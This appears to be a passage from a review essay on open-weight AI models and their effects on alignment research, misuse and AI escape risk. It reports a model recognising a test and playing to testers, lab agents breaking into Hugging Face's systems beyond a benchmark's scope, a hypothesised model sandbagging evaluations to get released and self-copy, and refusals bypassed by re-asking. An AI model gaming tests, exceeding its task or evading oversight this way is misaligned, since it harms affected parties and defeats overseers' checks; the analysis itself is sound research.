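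Chen and colleagues also ran one experiment that no outsider could have run. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, the agent raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent.

### Alignment through an API

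That experiment counts against Millidge's remark that "almost nothing can be done to align a model" through an API. The agent could write training data but not propose new training methods, roughly like a customer of a fine-tuning API. The main difference is that such customers start from the finished model. The agent also didn't need to look inside the model to measure its progress. It used Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and grades the transcripts. Anyone who can exchange messages with a model can run such an audit, just as Apollo could test GPT-4 for insider trading.

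Millidge's remark was about APIs that only take inputs and return outputs. If the developer also offers fine-tuning, outsiders can try to correct the failures they find.

Testing through text alone has a serious limit that grows as models improve. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning partly because a capable model may recognise a grader's preference in its prompt as a test, and then act as it thinks the testers want. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style the user preferred because it thought the testers wanted that. A researcher who saw only the answer might have concluded that the model cared more about users than about graders.

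### Supervised access as a substitute

In principle, developers could offer most of what these studies needed without publishing weights. An API that let researchers read and change activations would be enough for sparse autoencoders and activation addition. If it also allowed fine-tuning, they could have used it for most of the work on emergent misalignment. Supervised access can even provide more than an open release, such as the saved versions used in the o3 study. It could also help people who lack hardware, since a model with 120 billion parameters is free to download but expensive to run.

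Supervised access would be a poor replacement for open weights in other ways too. The developer chooses who gets access and has an interest in what they find, and if it withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the experiments. A student with an odd idea can start work on Pythia the same afternoon, without persuading a company that the idea is worth its time. Supervised access therefore suits a few established groups who study the newest models, but the many people whose ideas have no track record yet are better off with open weights.

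The two groups also need different models. Most of the work described here used open models well below the frontier, from Pythia-70M to the models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues chose. Alignment research could keep much of the benefit of openness if companies continued to release small models and offered supervised access to large ones. It would still lose some of that benefit, because a few failures may appear only in large models, and outsiders would have to rely on the developers' accounts of what those models do.

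### Safety and capabilities in papers on Llama 2

Even if open weights helped alignment, they may have helped capabilities as much. The only direct count is an informal one in a comment under Sam Marks's 2023 post *Thoughts on open source AI*. The commenter and Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, skimmed summaries of about 20 papers that cited Llama 2. They judged that about 7 did more for safety than for capabilities, 5 did more for capabilities, and 8 favoured neither. The commenter took this as weak evidence that releasing Llama 2 had been good so far.

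The 7-to-5 split in favour of safety, which leaves out 8 neutral papers, is very weak evidence that such papers favour safety more often. If each of the 12 non-neutral papers were equally likely to favour either side, 7 or more would favour safety about 39 per cent of the time. If the true ratio were 7 to 5, somebody would need to classify more than 200 non-neutral papers to have a good chance of distinguishing it from an even split.

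Counting papers has other problems that a larger sample would not fix. A paper can cite Llama 2 without using its weights, and one important paper can outweigh a dozen minor ones. Companies that use open models to improve their products often publish nothing, so the count probably misses more capabilities work than safety work.

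## Whether open models have become too capable to release

Millidge defended open releases partly because the open models of 2023 were weak and well behind the closed ones. Several writers who share his concern about existential risk have since looked for positions between free release and a ban. Others have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### Release after society has prepared

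Sam Marks proposed a compromise in *Thoughts on open source AI*, published in the same month as Millidge's essay. He modelled it on how cryptographers delay disclosing a newly discovered flaw until people have had time to fix it. After Google broke SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, the company gave everyone 90 days to stop using it.

Under Marks's plan, testers would examine a model before release using all the tools its future users would have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed model. If they found a serious new danger, the developer would report it and work with others until society could withstand it. For a model that wrote expert phishing messages, this might require a free tool that reliably detects them. For one that could explain how to make a new pathogen, it might require forcing every DNA-synthesis company to screen its orders. The developer could publish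 the weights only after such defenses were in place. The plan had no deadline, so a model would stay closed if nobody could defend against its dangers. Llama 2 would have passed at once, because Marks thought it probably enabled no significant new harm.

Marks only about half endorsed his own plan. He mainly feared that testers would miss dangers that millions of users might find, or that would appear only when people combined the released model with a newer closed one. One commenter thought the plan amounted to a ban, because nobody can show that a model enables no new harm, and the organisations that had to improve their defences would have no incentive to hurry. A reply limited the plan to large training runs, which would spare small developers but doesn't answer either point. Other commenters worried that better fine-tuning could make a model dangerous after its release, or that closed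 developers might pause over safety concerns while open ones carried on.

In July 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo adopted Marks's idea but wanted a fixed waiting period, so that red tape and special interests could not delay a release indefinitely. During that time people could use the model, perhaps through an API, to strengthen their defences. Ngo would require the waiting period only if open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones. He credited open source with progress in interpretability, and ideally wanted open models to trail closed ones by a year or two, which he believed they already did. But he expected attack to outpace defence in the long run, because human bodies would stay about as vulnerable as they are now. If he is right about that, some waiting periods will end before defences are ready.

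### Deaths now and risk later

In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if companies released the weights of models with that ability, it would cause roughly 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, though he was very uncertain.

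Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt estimated that COVID killed about 30 million people and thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching his total would take an increase of about 0.3 points or many deaths from other attacks. Valuing each life at $1–10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of release were that large.

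Millidge still thought release was probably better on balance. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected open weights to lower it by helping outside alignment research and by showing the public what AI can do. He estimated the expected death toll from powerful AI at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those numbers, a year of open release would offset its own harm if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. If it increased the toll by the same fraction, the harm would double. Nobody can measure effects that small, so his conclusion depends almost entirely on his judgement that open weights make a takeover less likely.

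Greenblatt called the deaths "a large tax in blood" and would not campaign for release, but he also advised people worried about a takeover not to campaign against it. He would probably oppose open weights once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 50 per cent, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He thought the case for release would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

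A commenter thought Greenblatt had overestimated the research benefit, because safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's full-size R1 and V3 models and mostly worked with much smaller ones of 8 or 32 billion parameters. Most of the alignment studies that depended on open weights also used small models. Someone predicted in reply that researchers would increasingly use somewhat bigger models.

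### The politics of a ban

In July 2026 more than a hundred companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. The signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed the letter in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He reports that supporters argue that criminals will get open models whatever the law says, and that other people can use the same models to defend themselves. Anthropic did not sign, but issued a statement supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander found this ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

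Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest had taken over the debate on all sides. Open models threaten the valuations of closed AI companies. Nvidia benefits if many customers train models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Academics, including Artzi, depend on open models for their research. He thought both sides also had serious arguments, namely that open models spread power more widely and that a closed developer is easier to regulate and hold liable.

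Alexander was neutral. He doubted that open weights would be sustainable in the long run, but thought a campaign for a ban would fail and use up goodwill that safety advocates needed for other causes. He expected governments to act after the first serious attack. He also thought the first AI-assisted biological attacks would be small, because AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. He conceded that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might not be one during the short period when a failure could serve as a warning.

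Another weakness of his plan is that a ban after the first attack could stop later releases, but people would still have copies of the model the attackers used. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that even a ban on future models would fail. Training a strong model costs little compared with running one for many users, so another country would eventually train and release one. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

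### How far behind open models are

Millidge said he would change his mind if open models pushed the frontier forward themselves and outcompeted the leading labs' models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, and repeated the following steps for each day of the period:

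1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Redraw the benchmark results at random many times and recalculate the scores each time, to see how much they depend on which results went in.
3. Find the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the open one. "Not clearly better" means that the open model won in at least 5 per cent of the redraws.
4. Count the days since that date.

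This test is generous to open models. If the open model had to score higher than the older model outright, the average lag would be six months. The real gap may be even larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their best models.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April. Its method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

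p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble public tests, so private tests are probably the better guide. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the best open model of June performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

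The lag seemed to shrink in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put it at about three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave a longer estimate of four months or more, with six as his best guess.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reported that Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 on their combination of benchmarks for AI agents. Taken at face value, that result would nearly meet Millidge's condition. But Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work and warned that developers can easily train for public benchmarks.

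By December the closed models were ahead again on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Raschka (2026) used to compare them with open models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Under this method the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so an estimate depends heavily on its date.

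### A shorter margin than expected

In these estimates, open models trail closed ones by about two to eight months, so Millidge's first condition has not been met. But the lag is far shorter than the two years Marks imagined or the one to two years Ngo wanted. Marks based his figure on Llama 2, which he thought was slightly worse than GPT-3.5, a model then 20 months old.

The length of the gap in 2023 is less clear. Epoch AI's method gives an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so by that measure the gap may never have stayed close to two years for long. Cloutier and colleagues found a much longer gap, since no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on their tests until July 2024. In their later comparisons, open models caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model in 8.5 months and with Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

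A month also brings more progress than it used to. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from the leading labs every 213 days on average in the period up to 2024, and every 51 days in the current period. The gap in ability may therefore have shrunk less than the gap in time. But the gap in time matters more to anyone preparing defences. A few months may be enough to repair software, but probably not to make every DNA-synthesis company screen its orders. One of Marks's commenters doubted that even two years would be enough to prepare for some dangers.

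Open models might still catch up completely. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of task that open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Interconnects predicts the opposite, because closed labs can learn from how millions of people use their products, and the Chinese companies that release open models may soon struggle to raise money. Neither forecast is strong evidence, because the first extends a short trend and the second depends on what investors do.

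### Agents that survive on their own

Millidge would also change his mind if the open-source community released code for capable agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet. The best-known breach by AI agents in 2026 involved a closed lab's models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, OpenAI gave its agents a programming benchmark in July, and they attacked Hugging Face's systems instead. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI then slowed its most advanced training while it improved security.

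The incident shows that agents can break into other people's systems without being told to, which is part of what Millidge feared, but the agents involved did not go on to run independently. It also supports his view that the labs would have more dangerous agents than the open-source community. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open models to fend off the attack.

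Open models have since acquired some of the necessary skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

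The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave Kimi K3 its instructions and initial access. They were measuring its skill as an attacker, not whether it would leave its users or keep itself running. A surviving agent would also need enough computing power to run a very large model, which it would have to buy or steal without anyone noticing. Kimi K3's results therefore do not show that the second condition has been met.

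Open weights would remove one obstacle, however, because an agent running on an open model can download its own weights, while one running on a closed model has to steal them before it can copy itself. The developer also could not switch off an agent running on an open model. Ngo thought that rogue AIs would gain little power by spreading across the internet, and worried more about AIs working inside influential institutions. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* feared that a dangerous model could deliberately do badly in its developer's tests so that the developer would release it and it could spread. Marks's plan also relies on tests before release, which would not catch such a model.

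### Misuse by people

Open models have changed most visibly in their potential for misuse, which was never one of Millidge's conditions. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the longer one from simulated networks, where an agent must carry out a long attack. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI later put the gap at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

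The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far. Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

UK AISI concluded that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's most advanced hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. Millidge expected existing institutions to handle misuse tolerably well, and capability tests don't show whether he was right. The organisations most exposed are probably those with the "small, weakly defended" systems that UK AISI and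 CAISI believe Kimi K3 can attack by itself.

For biology, open models may already have passed the level that worried Greenblatt. Claude Opus 4 scores 143 on Epoch AI's index. In July 2025, two months after Opus 4 came out, Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen model that scores 146. The difference is within the margin of error, and a model can match another overall without matching its knowledge of viruses. But open models have improved for more than a year since then. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. Anyone who runs the model can also remove its remaining refusals. Greenblatt's proposed precautions, such as leaving virology out of the training data and screening DNA orders, are therefore relevant to current models as well as future ones.
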